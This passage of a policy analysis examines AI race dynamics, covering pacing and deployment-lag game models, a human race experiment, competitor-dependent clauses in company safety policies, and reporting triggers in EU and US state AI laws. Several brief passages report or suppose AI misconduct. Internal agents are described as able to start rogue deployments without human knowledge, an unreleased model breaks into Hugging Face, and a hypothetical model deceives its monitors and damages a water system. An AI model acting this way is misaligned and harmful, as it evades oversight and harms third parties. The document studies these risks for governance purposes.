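| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.364 | 9% worse |
| 0.1 | 0.05 | 5% | 0.380 | 5% worse |
| 0.27 | 0.13 | 14% | 0.400 | equal |
| 0.5 | 0.25 | 28% | 0.418 | 5% better |

With a lag of 0.1, the firm that breaks away earns about 0.090 before its rival responds, instead of 0.088 from pacing. Afterwards it earns 0.290 instead of 0.312, so it loses more from the punishment than it gained from the head start. With a lag of 0.5, it earns 0.300 before the response instead of 0.285, and 0.118 afterwards instead of 0.115. Its lead is now so large that even the race meant to punish it is worth slightly more to it than pacing. That race is certain to end in disaster eventually, but a firm that discounts the future this heavily accepts that.

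In this example, firms can sustain pacing only if the lag is no longer than about 0.27. This limit rises with the hazard, from about 0.09 at a hazard of 0.6 to about 0.61 at 0.9. At a hazard of 1 or more, firms can sustain pacing at any lag, because neither would want to race even if its rival could never find out. Below 0.5, they cannot sustain it at any lag. So hidden progress matters most at the hazard levels where firms would pace only because they expect their rival to respond. At every lag, both firms racing is also an equilibrium.

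Fudenberg and Koh conclude that firms can benefit from committing to reveal internal progress before deployment, for example by having an embedded evaluator such as METR track their research. This commitment shortens the lag without making the model's release earlier.

### How long the lag is

Public figures for the lag are scarce, and the clearest one comes from 2026. According to *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use* (Maheshwari, O'Brien and colleagues), developers use their most advanced models internally for weeks or months before a possible release. Anthropic had Mythos Preview, a model with advanced cyberattack skills, available internally for at least six weeks before announcing it. That is a minimum for a single model, and it counts from when staff could use the model, which was after Anthropic first knew what it could do.

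The model has no natural unit of time, so six weeks can't be compared directly with the limit of 0.27. The example shows the direction of the lag's effect, but not how many weeks are too many. If a unit were a year, 0.27 would be about 14 weeks and six weeks would be short enough. But the example's discount rate would then be 3 a year, which makes a dollar next year worth five cents today. If firms discount at a more ordinary 10 percent a year, a unit is thirty years and the limit is about eight years. Profits in the example would then grow far more slowly than those of AI companies do.

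The amount of progress the lag conceals matters most, and it may have grown. If the sevenfold acceleration Cotra and Denain found in OpenAI's pretraining figures is real, a six-week lag now hides as much progress on that measure as a lag of about ten months would have before.

Developers spend part of the lag on safety testing. A rule requiring longer testing before release would therefore give rivals less warning of what was coming, unless the developer also reported the model's capabilities during testing. The essay *Beware delaying public deployment* also warns that if long delays let internal models run far ahead of public ones, progress is more likely to outpace society's ability to understand it and react.

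METR has tried an arrangement like the one Fudenberg and Koh propose. For its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave METR access to their most capable internal models, along with non-public information about capabilities and the pace of progress. METR did the assessment between 16 February and 16 March and did not tie it to any public release. METR's *June 2026 progress report* (2026) calls periodic assessment of a whole company much more promising than the usual assessment of one model at release. METR tentatively plans another round for late 2026.

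The trial would have been of little use for conditional restraint, though. METR published its report on 19 May, nine weeks after the assessment ended, so competitors learned about February later than they would have by waiting six weeks for a release. METR also tried not to invite comparisons between the companies, let them redact non-public information, and allowed any of them to withdraw without the public knowing. It says it didn't design the pilot to provide robust accountability. These terms suit an assessment of risk inside a company. A rival deciding whether to keep pacing needs less information but needs it sooner. In the grim trigger, it needs to know only whether the other firm is still keeping to the pace.

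### When news of a stop travels slowly

In the July paper, *Racing to Ruin*, each firm instead chooses when to stop. It develops at full speed until then and can't start again. The danger comes from pushing the frontier forward, so it ends when both firms have stopped. After that, the firms keep earning profits from what they have already built.

Fudenberg and Koh prove that if each firm sees at once when the other stops, neither goes past the point at which it would stop even if it believed its rival's technology had frozen at its current level. A firm that stops there knows its rival will see this and stop too. The firms still go at least as far as a monopolist would, and in many cases further.

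Fudenberg and Koh then assume the news arrives after a random delay. If the average delay is long enough, there is an equilibrium in which neither firm ever stops and disaster is certain, though there may also be equilibria in which they stop. If the delay is short enough, both firms stop in every equilibrium, but they overshoot the ceiling because each would rather stop second. The expected overshoot is at most roughly proportional to the average delay.

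How short the delay has to be depends heavily on how much firms value the future. In one example from Fudenberg and Koh, an endless race becomes an equilibrium only if news takes more than 15 units of time to arrive on average, even though an unchecked race would end in disaster after one unit on average. Pacing can last despite such slow news because the firms are patient and value a safe future more than eight times as much as the race. In the deployment-lag example above, the firms are impatient and value pacing only 10 percent more than racing, so a much shorter delay is enough to undo pacing.

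Faster news can also make it harder for firms to stop racing if they doubt each other. Fudenberg and Koh add the possibility that a rival is reckless and will never stop. In the same example, suppose each firm thinks there is only about an 8 percent chance that its rival would ever stop. When news takes more than about 2.3 units of time on average, there is an equilibrium in which both firms stop at once. When it takes between about 0.6 and 2.3 units, every equilibrium is a race that never ends. News in this range is quick enough that a firm loses little by racing until it sees that its rival has stopped, and since both firms reason this way, neither stops. A firm benefits from stopping first and waiting for its rival to follow only when the average delay is below about 0.6.

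This happens only within a narrow range of beliefs. In the example, each firm has to put the chance that its rival would stop at between about 7 and 12 percent. Still, competitors in that range see each other as almost certainly reckless, and some people do talk about foreign rivals that way.

### Why observation helps in one game and harms in another

In the pacing model, firms that see less of what their rivals are doing are less able to hold back, whereas in the 2013 race model, publishing capabilities can add danger. Teams in the 2013 model learn how strong their rivals are, while firms in the pacing model learn what their rivals are doing and whether they have broken the pace. Publication is dangerous in the one-shot 2013 model when teams are close, but this is also when permanent pacing starts in the repeated pacing model.

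The two models also make opposite assumptions about the ability to respond. Teams in the 2013 model move only once, so they can't respond at all. In the pacing model, a firm that sees its rival break away immediately moves to full speed, which is as fast as its rival's. A real developer may lack the chips or staff to accelerate on demand. The firm that broke away would then keep extending its lead after its rival found out, so the threat of a response would deter it less.

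Repeated moves alone are not enough if the race is short. *To regulate or not* (Han, Pereira and colleagues, 2019) simulates a population of developers who race in pairs over many rounds and tend to copy whoever earns more. Developers who ignore safety move 1.5 times as fast but risk a setback that wipes out their earnings. Some developers are always safe, some never are, and some start safe and then copy their rival's last move.

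When the prize for finishing is large and close, unsafe developers take over unless the chance of a setback is above about 78 percent. Between 33 and 78 percent, all developers would be better off if everyone were safe, but they still end up unsafe. Adding developers who copy their rival's last move doesn't change this. In a long race, safe developers and copiers usually prevail, and when unsafe behaviour is rarely detected, copiers hold out against unsafe rivals better than developers who are always safe. Copiers have this advantage only if enough rounds remain for retaliation to matter.

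The same condition helps determine which model fits a given moment. If a hidden lead of a few weeks would be enough for a developer to win, its rivals have no time to respond and the situation resembles the one-shot game. If leads are temporary and the firms expect to compete for years, it resembles the pacing game. A disclosure rule could therefore help early in a race and do harm near the end. Its effect also depends on what it reveals. A report that a company is still keeping to an agreed pace supports restraint without showing who is ahead. Detailed test scores show both whether a company is keeping to the pace and who is ahead, and neither model covers the two effects together.

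### What the pacing model leaves out

Fudenberg and Koh model only two firms. In their July paper, they note that the ceiling on the frontier also holds for any number of firms if they all see every stop immediately, since each firm that stops can count on the others to follow. They do not extend the deployment lag to more firms, which is harder to do. With five firms, any of them might break away unseen, and under a grim trigger, one firm that does so ends the pacing for all five.

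Reports in the model arrive late but are always accurate, whereas real measurements of capability are noisy. Under the grim trigger, one mistaken measurement would start a race that never ends. Firms could agree to ignore small discrepancies, but each could then cheat by a small amount. A competitor that had promised to slow down only as long as OpenAI did would have had to decide whether the disputed acceleration in OpenAI's pretraining figures was real.

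In the race model, a firm's internal AI systems also do no harm until the firm deploys them. METR judged that in February and March 2026 the AI agents inside the companies it assessed plausibly had the means, motive and opportunity to start small rogue deployments, in which agents run without human knowledge or permission. It expected these to become much harder to shut down within months. If a hidden AI system can cause a disaster, the lag exposes the rival to a danger it can't see, in addition to the head start that Fudenberg and Koh describe.

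The safety threshold also rises at the same speed whatever the firms do. In practice, firms that slow down might move researchers to safety work, which would make pacing more attractive. Better models might have the opposite effect by speeding up safety research.

A rival outside the arrangement could undo it. The hazard depends only on the most capable firm, so if a third developer races past the two that are pacing, they face the danger it creates whatever they do, and they give up profits without becoming any safer. Fudenberg and Koh think their results may also apply to competition between the United States and China, but that only changes who the two players are, and the model still has no outside rival. If two American companies pace while a Chinese developer of similar strength does not, watching each other closely will not be enough to keep them pacing.

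## How people and companies react to news of a rival's progress

The firms in Fudenberg and Koh's models and the teams in the 2013 race model always choose their best reply. Real people misjudge their interests, and companies act through written policies that somebody has to interpret. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, Fernández Domingos and Han (2026) put people into a small AI race and recorded when they chose speed over safety. The best evidence about companies is in the safety policies published by Anthropic and OpenAI, which both have clauses that depend on what competitors do.

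### A race between strangers

Fernández Domingos and Han recruited people online, paired them at random and asked each to play a company competing for "technological supremacy". In every round, both players chose Safe or Unsafe at the same time. Safe moved a player forward by 1 step and Unsafe by 1.5 steps. From the fifth round on, each round had a 20 percent chance of being the last, so a race lasted nine rounds on average.

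The player with more steps at the end won 100 points, worth £2, and tied players split the prize. Players also earned points each round. Two Safe players got 1 each and two Unsafe players got 2 each. If one chose Safe and the other Unsafe, the Unsafe player got 2.4 and the Safe player 0.6. Choosing Unsafe therefore earned a player 1.4 more points per round, whatever the opponent did.

Playing Unsafe more often raised a player's chance of a setback, which wiped out all of their earnings. The chance was the share of rounds in which the player had chosen Unsafe, multiplied by a maximum of 10, 60 or 90 percent, depending on the group. With a maximum of 60 percent, someone who chose Unsafe in three rounds out of nine had a 20 percent chance of a setback. Only winners and tied players could suffer a setback, and it did not harm the opponent.

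The rules imply the following expected earnings, in points, for the first player named in each row of a nine-round race.

| Choices | Maximum risk 10% | Maximum risk 60% | Maximum risk 90% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always Safe against always Safe | 59 | 59 | 59 |
| Always Unsafe against always Unsafe | 61 | 27 | 7 |
| Always Unsafe against always Safe | 109 | 49 | 12 |
| Unsafe once against always Safe | 109 | 103 | 99 |

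At the two higher risk levels, a careful pair earns far more than a reckless pair. But against a careful rival, a single Unsafe choice is enough to win by half a step, at a risk of 7 or 10 percent. As in the 2013 model, a tiny lead wins the whole prize, so tied players have a strong reason to choose Unsafe once.

### What the players did

Before collecting data, Fernández Domingos and Han registered two sets of hypotheses. They expected players to be more careful at a maximum risk of 90 percent than at 60 percent. In simulations by Han and colleagues, unsafe developers stop taking over above 78 percent, which lies between these two levels. Fernández Domingos and Han also expected a player's general attitude to risk, measured with a choice between gambles, to predict Unsafe choices.

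Neither expectation held. From the second round on, players chose Unsafe about 56 percent of the time at both levels, and their choice of gamble did not significantly predict how they played. Fernández Domingos and Han then added the 10 percent group, in which the figure was 64 percent. This group differed significantly from the other two in simple comparisons, but not in regressions that control for players' backgrounds and attitudes to risk. The groups also differed in makeup, with South Africans accounting for 69 percent of the 10 percent group and 23 percent of the 60 percent group.

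The remaining results come from an exploratory analysis that the researchers ran after their planned tests had failed. Across 2,888 choices by 338 participants, the strongest pattern was that players were more likely to choose Unsafe if their opponent had just done so. In the fullest regressions, an opponent's Unsafe choice raised the log-odds of an Unsafe reply by 0.61 to 0.64, which would move a player from choosing Unsafe half the time to about 65 percent of the time.

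The size of this effect depends on the method. In the type of regression that Fernández Domingos and Han registered in advance, the effect falls to 0.28, which would raise 50 percent only to 57 percent, and it narrowly misses the usual standard of statistical significance (p = 0.057). That regression gives each pair its own baseline, which may also absorb some of the influence the two players had on each other early in the race, so the smaller estimate isn't clearly the better one.

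The evidence for the claim in the paper's title is weaker. After a round in which both players chose Safe, each extra step of lead lowered the log-odds of an Unsafe choice by 0.30 (p = 0.048), so players who had fallen behind took more risk. Without a control for each player's first choice, the drop is 0.24 and not significant. After a round in which both chose Unsafe, the combined estimates imply that each step of lead raised the log-odds by about 0.2, so the player in front was slightly more likely to choose Unsafe again. In a simpler regression with a single estimate for all situations, the effect of a lead is also slightly positive.

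A player can get ahead in this game only by choosing Unsafe more often than the opponent, so position is hard to separate from behaviour. Fernández Domingos and Han therefore describe their estimates as associations and warn against reading them as the causal effect of one round on the next.

They also built a simulation with four types of player. One always plays Safe, one always plays Unsafe, and the other two copy the opponent's last move, with one starting Safe and the other Unsafe. When imitation of successful players is strong, the simulation favours constant Unsafe play at a maximum risk of 10 percent, copiers that start Unsafe at 60 percent, and copiers that start Safe at 90 percent. Two copiers that start with the same move keep playing it for the whole race. The simulation fits the experiment best when imitation is weak and players often switch at random, so it reproduces the broad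 pattern but does not show that real players follow these rules.

### What the experiment leaves untested

Every player saw the opponent's choices, earnings, risk and position after each round, so the experiment doesn't show whether people would have been more careful with less information. Fernández Domingos and Han suggest transparency as one way to reduce the pressure to match an unsafe rival, and they list it among the mechanisms that future experiments should test. However, their players already had full information and chose Unsafe more than half the time.

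A follow-up could randomly assign pairs to see nothing about each other, only each other's choices, or both choices and positions. Comparing the first two groups would show whether seeing a rival's choices helps people hold back, and comparing the last two would show the effect of also learning who is ahead.

Fernández Domingos and Han summarise earlier contest experiments in which people took more risk when their chance of winning was low or when the winner took more of the prize. They add that the effect varies with the rules of the contest, people's relative standing and whether they had won before. Few of these studies involve repeated races in which speed itself creates danger. Fernández Domingos and Han cite a patent-race experiment that Zizzo published in 2002 as a partial exception because it had repeated moves and uncertainty about the technology.

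The stakes also limit what the game can show about AI. A player could lose the prize and a few points to a reckless opponent, but the opponent's setback did the player no harm, so players had no reason to fear a rival's accident. In the 2013 model, a disaster harms every team. The players were also individuals playing for a few pounds over about twenty minutes, while a developer's decision passes through managers, lawyers and a written policy.

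### Safety policies that depend on competitors

Anthropic was the first company to publish a safety framework for its most advanced models, and 11 others have since adopted similar ones, according to GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*. In the original version, Anthropic committed to pause development and deployment if it couldn't put the required precautions in place before reaching the next level of capability. Many people took this as a promise to pause regardless of what rivals did. *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, by an advocate of the later changes, accepts that Anthropic gave that impression but says the company had always reserved the right to revise key commitments if other developers did not make similar ones.

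Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0*, which took effect on 24 February 2026, made explicit that the company's safety commitments depend partly on what its rivals do. Anthropic separates what it plans to do in any case from what it recommends for the whole industry, and it will not promise to follow the industry recommendations on its own. It argues that if a careful developer pauses while others carry on without strong protections, the least careful developers set the pace. Anthropic says this has not happened yet but is likely enough to prepare for.

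An appendix to Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), which took effect in July, sets out three commitments that depend on competitors. The first two apply only to "highly capable" models, meaning those that could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, or whose contribution to research has plausibly helped to double the pace of AI progress.

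OpenAI added a clause about rivals to its *Preparedness Framework* in April 2025. In *Updating our Preparedness Framework*, the company said that it might adjust its requirements if another leading developer released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. It would first confirm that the risks had changed, acknowledge the adjustment publicly, and check that the adjustment did not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It would also keep its safeguards "at a level more protective", presumably than the rival's. The *Preparedness Framework* defines severe harm as the death or grave injury of thousands of people or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

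| Company and clause | What the company must know | What follows |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, when in the lead | Clear evidence that no competitor will soon have a highly capable model | Delay as needed until there is a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, or until the lead is no longer significant |
| Anthropic, when competitors are safe | Strong evidence that every competitor with such a model, or about to have one, can make that argument | Match or exceed their precautions, with delays if needed |
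| Anthropic, when a competitor has a better precaution | Strong evidence that it is significantly better and costs Anthropic no more to adopt | A significant effort to match it, but not necessarily a delay |
| OpenAI, when a rival is less careful | Confirmation that a released high-risk system lacks comparable safeguards | Permission to adjust its own requirements |

OpenAI may not keep its clause. In August 2026 it said it was rewriting the whole framework because its models were approaching or crossing thresholds first set out there, Free Press Journal reported in *OpenAI To Rewrite Preparedness Framework, Pauses Frontier RL Training*.

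### How one company's report changes another's safeguards

Suppose Larkfield, the invented developer from the first section, adopts Anthropic's first clause. Larkfield has a highly capable model, believes it is a year ahead, and is delaying release while it works on the safety case. A competitor then publishes test results that put it only a month behind. Larkfield no longer has a significant lead, so its commitment to delay ends. If the results instead put the competitor two years behind, Larkfield would have better evidence of its lead and a stronger obligation to wait.

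If the competitor publishes nothing, the outcome depends on what else Larkfield knows. The clause requires clear evidence that no rival is close, so a developer that can't tell where its rivals stand has made no promise to delay, just as if the race were close. Requiring all developers to report their capabilities could therefore bring the clause into force when one developer is far ahead, but it could also end a delay based on a mistaken belief in a lead.

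Reports about safety work differently. Anthropic's second clause becomes binding when the company learns that its competitors can show that their most capable models are safe. The evidence has to cover all of these competitors, so the clause does not apply if even one capable developer reveals nothing about its precautions. If every developer had only this clause, each could wait for the others to show that they were safe first, like the simulated copiers that start Unsafe. Anthropic, however, also has precautions that it plans to maintain whatever its rivals do.

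Under OpenAI's clause, a report that reveals a rival's weak safeguards can lead OpenAI to loosen its own. OpenAI promises to announce any such change, so other developers would then learn that another company had weakened its safeguards. Each step could be reasonable for the company taking it, as in the example with teams A and B.

Rivals' reports can also affect Anthropic's decisions through the Risk Reports it publishes every three to six months. If Anthropic judges that AI systems like its own impose a high risk across the industry, but argues for going ahead partly because its systems add relatively little to that risk, it must describe how its capabilities and precautions compare with its competitors' and how the comparison affected its decision. If this argument plays a major role, the board and an oversight body, the Long-Term Benefit Trust, must both approve the report. The more dangerous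 a competitor's published results look, the smaller Anthropic's contribution to the risk will seem. Anthropic partly guards against this by promising to acknowledge when its models pose a significant risk in absolute terms.

OpenAI's disclosures of August 2026 could have pushed a rival to speed up or to take more precautions. In *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), OpenAI announced that it could not rule out critical cyber capabilities in its unreleased model Astra, one day after reaching that conclusion. It also reported large advances in coding, which matter for automated research. A competitor could take this as a sign that its lead was shrinking. Later that month, according to Constantin's *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (2026), OpenAI described stricter monitoring that adds about 20 percent in computing overhead.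 That overhead matters because Anthropic's third clause requires it to try to match a better precaution only if it can do so at a cost similar to or lower than its competitor's.

During the same events, OpenAI disclosed that one of its unreleased models had broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Free Press Journal reports that Anthropic afterwards said it had found evidence that its own models had breached real systems during testing. OpenAI's admission may have led Anthropic to check its records, but the order of events does not prove it.

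### How well this evidence fits the models

The models predict that publishing capabilities makes close rivals less careful. The experiment doesn't test this, because its regressions assume that each extra step of lead has the same effect, so they cannot show whether players took the most risk when nearly level. Anthropic's first clause gives the prediction some support, because it commits a leading company to the strictest standard only while it is clearly ahead, much as the leader in the 2013 model keeps complete safety only if the gap is wide enough. But a close rival removes only Anthropic's promise to delay. The company's ordinary precautions stay in place, and it says it would strongly consider pausing in other circumstances too.

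There is less support for the idea of the discouraged laggard, an actor who stops taking risks on learning that it is far behind. In both the experiment and earlier contest research, people who were losing tended to gamble more. But the experiment gave losing players no reason to stop, because they faced no risk of a setback and Unsafe earned more in every round, even for a player with no hope of winning. The company clauses don't address developers that are far behind. Anthropic's reasoning about relative risk could even make it easier for such a developer to continue, because stronger competitors would already account for most of the danger.

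The evidence best supports conditional behaviour. Players responded to their opponents' last move, and both companies have written rules that depend on what others do. In *OpenAI proposes shared safety checks before labs build more capable AI* (2026), an AI-assisted summary of a company post, OpenAI argues that a developer holding back alone can lose ground, and proposes thresholds that every developer would have to meet before continuing. Yet OpenAI was not only copying its rivals, because it had already moved first by pausing training and evaluation of its most capable models, at what it calls a competitive cost.

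But players in the experiment copied each other's risks as well as each other's caution, even though they saw every choice immediately. Their races were also short, and Han and colleagues found that copying does little to keep developers safe in short races. Companies would have to act on much older information. A Risk Report can describe Anthropic's position as it stood up to 30 days before publication, so if the next report comes six months later, a competitor relying only on these reports could be using seven-month-old information. Anthropic shortens this delay for large jumps by promising a separate analysis within 30 days of finding that an internal model poses significantly greater risks of sabotage or automated research than any it has analysed publicly. For smaller advances, a rival that has promised to match Anthropic's pace would have to wait for the next report.

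## What triggers a report: thresholds, timing and detail in frontier AI laws

Anthropic and OpenAI decide when to report under their own safety policies, which they can rewrite. Laws in the European Union and three American states now set some of the timing, each by tying reports to events such as a large training run, a release or an accident. The choice of event determines how old the information is when it reaches anyone outside the company, and so whether a rival could still respond to it.

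### The European Union

The EU's AI Act of 2024 places extra duties on developers of "general-purpose AI models with systemic risk", roughly those as capable as the most advanced models of the day. As adopted, the Act presumes that a model is in this group if its training took more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations. The European Commission's text of *Article 52*, as amended to July 2026, gives the developer at most two weeks to notify the Commission, counted from the day the model meets the condition or the day it "becomes known that it will be met". Developers reserve computing power well before a large training run, so they can owe the notification before training starts.

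The notification must include enough information to show that the model meets the condition. For the compute presumption, that is an amount of computation rather than a test result. A developer can add arguments that its model poses no systemic risk despite its size. The Commission can also designate a model that nobody has notified, on its own initiative or after an alert from a panel of scientists. The Commission must publish a list of the models with systemic risk and keep it up to date while protecting trade secrets. Article 52 sets no deadline for adding a newly notified model to the list.

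Developers of these models must then evaluate them, reduce the risks, report serious incidents and keep the models secure, according to CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University. A Code of Practice explains how to meet these duties. Signing it is voluntary, and artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025) notes that developers may show compliance in other ways. The duties apply from August 2025 and the Commission enforces them from August 2026, according to the same overview.

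The safety chapter of the European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025) requires every signatory to have a framework, a document explaining how it judges and reduces risk. The signatory has to confirm the framework within four weeks of notifying the Commission and at least two weeks before the model goes on the market. It then has five business days to give an unredacted copy to the AI Office, which supervises these models for the Commission.

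The framework's timeline forecasts would interest a competitor more than anything else in it. For each risk they sort into tiers, signatories must estimate when they expect to have a model above the highest tier that any of their models has reached. They can give a range of dates or a probability distribution, must state their assumptions, and may draw on forecasts made with other developers. The frameworks that the American states require contain no such forecast.

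Before release, the signatory sends the AI Office a Model Report. ALLAI's *GPAI COP Policy Analysis* (2025) describes the report as an account of the model's characteristics and how the developer assessed and reduced the risks. After release, the signatory has two days to report that a model has caused, or may reasonably have caused, a serious disruption of critical infrastructure. It has five days to report a serious cybersecurity breach, according to BCLP's *The EU's General Purpose AI Code of Practice*.

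### Three American states with one template

California's *Senate Bill 53* (SB 53, 2025), the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act introduced in the first section, covers every "frontier developer". The term means anyone who has trained or begun to train a general model with more than 10²⁶ operations, ten times the EU figure. The count includes fine-tuning and reinforcement learning, two ways of adjusting a model after its initial training. Most of the duties fall on "large frontier developers", which, together with their affiliates, also had revenue above $500 million in the previous calendar year.

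A large developer must publish a framework that describes how it sets and tests for capability thresholds, chooses precautions, uses outside evaluators and manages the risk from using its models internally. It must review the framework every year. If it makes a material change, it has 30 days to publish the new version and a justification.

Under SB 53, a frontier developer must publish a transparency report by the day it releases a new or substantially modified model. A smaller developer's report needs only basic information, such as the release date, supported languages, intended uses and contact details. A large developer must also summarize its catastrophic risk assessments and their results, and state how far outside evaluators were involved. The law defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than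 50 people, or to over $1 billion of damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve the model helping with weapons of mass destruction, carrying out a cyberattack or serious crime unsupervised, or escaping control.

Developers also send two further reports to the state's Office of Emergency Services. Every three months, or on another reasonable schedule it chooses, a large developer must submit a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use. All frontier developers must report a "critical safety incident" within 15 days of discovering it. If someone is in imminent danger of death or serious injury, the developer must instead report within 24 hours to an appropriate authority, such as the police. The state's incident form requires only the date, the reason the incident qualifies, a short statement of what happened and whether it involved internal use.

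New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* reports that the governor signed a first version in December 2025 after negotiating changes with lawmakers. That version identified large developers by compute, and Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act* explains that the amendment replaced this with California's revenue test. The amended text, the New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026), follows SB 53 almost clause by clause. The main difference is that developers must report an incident within 72 hours of learning enough to reasonably believe that one has occurred. Frameworks must describe the developer's methods "in detail", and developers need the state's agreement to use a different schedule for their internal-use summaries.

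In July 2026, Illinois became the third state to adopt the template (Davis Wright Tremaine, *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law*, 2026). It has the same 72-hour window as New York (Skadden, *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*, 2026). The engrossed bill requires risk summaries in a machine-readable format, to make developers' claims about their models easier to verify (Illinois General Assembly, *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*). From January 2027, large developers must also file a disclosure statement that lists owners, offices and contacts but nothing about capability. The framework duty and a yearly independent audit begin in January 2028.

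None of the three states requires developers to publish test scores. Large developers must publish summaries, and they may redact trade secrets if they describe what kind of information they removed and why. California accepts a system card, the long document that developers already publish with a new model, in place of a separate report. Developers could therefore legally publish far less detail than competitors now find in system cards.

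### One model, from plan to incident

Suppose Larkfield decides on 1 February 2028 to train a model with 3 × 10²⁶ operations. Its revenue is above $500 million, but its earlier models were all too small for these laws to apply. It sells in the EU and has signed the Code, and the laws have not changed since the end of 2026. Training runs from day 30 to day 130. Staff start using the model on day 150, and Larkfield releases it on day 195. On day 240, Larkfield discovers that copies of the model deceived Larkfield's monitoring software, broke into a water company's control system and damaged that system beyond repair.

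| Day | Event or deadline | Who learns what | Rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Larkfield approves the training run | Nobody outside the company learns anything | None |
| 14 | EU notification due | The Commission learns the planned amount of computation | AI Act |
| 30 | Training starts | The public can read Larkfield's framework | California, New York, Illinois |
| 49 | EU framework due | The AI Office reads the framework in full, with the forecast | Code of Practice |
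| 122 | First internal-use summary due | State agencies learn nothing of the model, which staff do not yet use | California, New York, Illinois |
| 150 | Staff start using the model | Nobody outside the company learns anything | None |
| 195 | Release | The AI Office has the Model Report; the public reads the transparency report and can try the model | Code of Practice; California, New York, Illinois |
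| 214 | Second internal-use summary due | State agencies learn of the risk from internal use | California, New York, Illinois |
| 242 | Two days after discovery of the break-in | The AI Office learns of the incident | Code of Practice |
| 243 | 72 hours after discovery | The New York and Illinois authorities learn of it | New York, Illinois |
| 255 | 15 days after discovery | California's Office of Emergency Services learns of it | California |
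| 335 | Annual state reports (1 January 2029) | The public sees anonymised, combined information on incidents | California, New York, Illinois |

Rivals can learn something when a developer new to these rules publishes its framework on day 30. A company with Larkfield's revenue must publish one once it has begun a training run above 10²⁶ operations, so rivals who hadn't heard about the run could guess that it had started. They couldn't be sure, because many developers publish frameworks voluntarily. They would learn nothing new from the same publication by Anthropic or Google, since they already know that both companies train models of this size.

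State agencies learn about the internal use 19 days after the public can try the model. Because due dates are three months apart, a six-week period of internal use will often fall between them. If the period is equally likely to start at any point in the quarter, there is about a 46 percent chance that it includes a due date. Anthropic used Mythos Preview internally for at least six weeks before announcing it, so a model with a similar history would more often than not reach the public before the summary that covers it reaches the state.

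### Where each trigger fails

Compute is the only trigger in these laws that can take effect before a model exists, because developers plan it in advance. However, it measures the resources used to build a model, not the model's capability. Suppose, for illustration, that better methods cut the computation needed for a given capability by two thirds a year. What Larkfield builds with 3 × 10²⁶ operations would then take 10²⁶ a year later and about 3.3 × 10²⁵ a year after that. By the second year, another company could build an equally dangerous model and have no obligations under the American state laws, although the EU presumption would still apply. Any steady gain in efficiency would eventually have the same effect. Developers can also train a small model on the answers of a large one. The state definitions count the computation used for the small model's own training and later changes to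 it, but do not mention the computation used for the large one.

A fixed threshold also covers more and more ordinary models as chips get cheaper. California's Department of Technology must recommend updates to the definitions every year from January 2027. It must weigh whether developers can tell before training that the law will cover them, whether the test is simple and whether outsiders can check it. Those criteria favour compute over any measure of capability, so the department may recommend a new number more often than a new kind of trigger. The legislature would then have to pass any change. The Commission can move faster, because it can designate a model below the threshold without a new law.

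A revenue threshold spares small companies the cost of compliance, but it works badly for a company that has investors' money and few customers. A laboratory that raises billions of dollars and sells nothing would be an ordinary frontier developer in all three states, however large its training runs. It would have to report incidents and, if it released a model, produce the short transparency report, but it would not need a framework or summaries of internal use. Because the test uses revenue from the previous calendar year, a company that first earns $500 million in 2028 becomes a large developer only in January 2029. In Polborn's model, the player most willing to gamble sets the level of risk for everyone, and a developer with no product to protect might well be that player. SB 53 includes a finding that smaller developers may pose significant catastrophic risk in future and that the state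 may then need more legislation.

Capability tests come closest to measuring what lawmakers worry about, but under the state laws a test score does not trigger a report. The laws let developers define their own capability thresholds, and crossing one triggers precautions inside the company. The public sees a summary of the test results when the model is released. Under the Code, signatories also run lighter tests at points they choose, such as a date or an amount of computation used so far. If Larkfield sets its threshold for cyber capability higher than a competitor does, "threshold crossed" means different things in their reports. Test results also depend on how hard the testers try, which lets a developer understate or overstate what its model can do.

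Internal use is a useful trigger because a hidden model can be dangerous and can also speed up research. However, the state laws require summaries on a schedule, not when staff start using a much stronger model. The summaries cover "any assessment" of catastrophic risk from internal use, so a developer that has done few assessments has little to report.

Deployment is the easiest event for an outsider to verify. Under the state definition, which is fairly broad, a developer deploys a model by making it available to a third party for use, so on a plain reading even a limited release to a few customers requires a public report. Giving a model to an outside evaluator does not count. The deployment trigger also doesn't cover a model that a company keeps for its own research. Each developer's framework defines which modifications are substantial enough to need a new report, so companies that update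 a model every few weeks can set different thresholds.

The state definition of a reportable incident is narrow. It covers harm that has already occurred from a catastrophic risk. It also covers loss of control of a model, and theft of or tampering with model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model), but only if someone is hurt. A model that deceives its developer to get around its controls counts only if this happens outside a test designed to provoke it and shows materially greater catastrophic risk. Larkfield's accident in the first section, where a test copy reached an outside server, would probably not qualify, because nobody was hurt and nothing suggests deception. By the same reading, the break-in at Hugging Face would have required a report only if OpenAI's model had deceived its developer in that way. Singer and colleagues' Carnegie study *Trust but Verify* lists getting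 the government enough information about serious incidents among California's unfinished tasks.

### Timing, detail and the race

The race models contain no statutes, so applying them to these laws is inference and not a finding.

Reports filed before or during training should affect a race most if rivals can read them. Larkfield owes its EU notification 181 days before release, so a competitor would have six months to react if the Commission published it at once. In Fudenberg and Koh's pacing model, early publication helps because a firm gains less from breaking an agreed pace if its rival finds out sooner. In the 2013 model, it could lead a close rival to give up safety while the outcome is still open. Either effect may be small, because a planned amount of computation is a weak sign of capability. The Code's forecast of the next risk tier would be far more informative, so keeping it confidential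 matters more than for any other document in the table.

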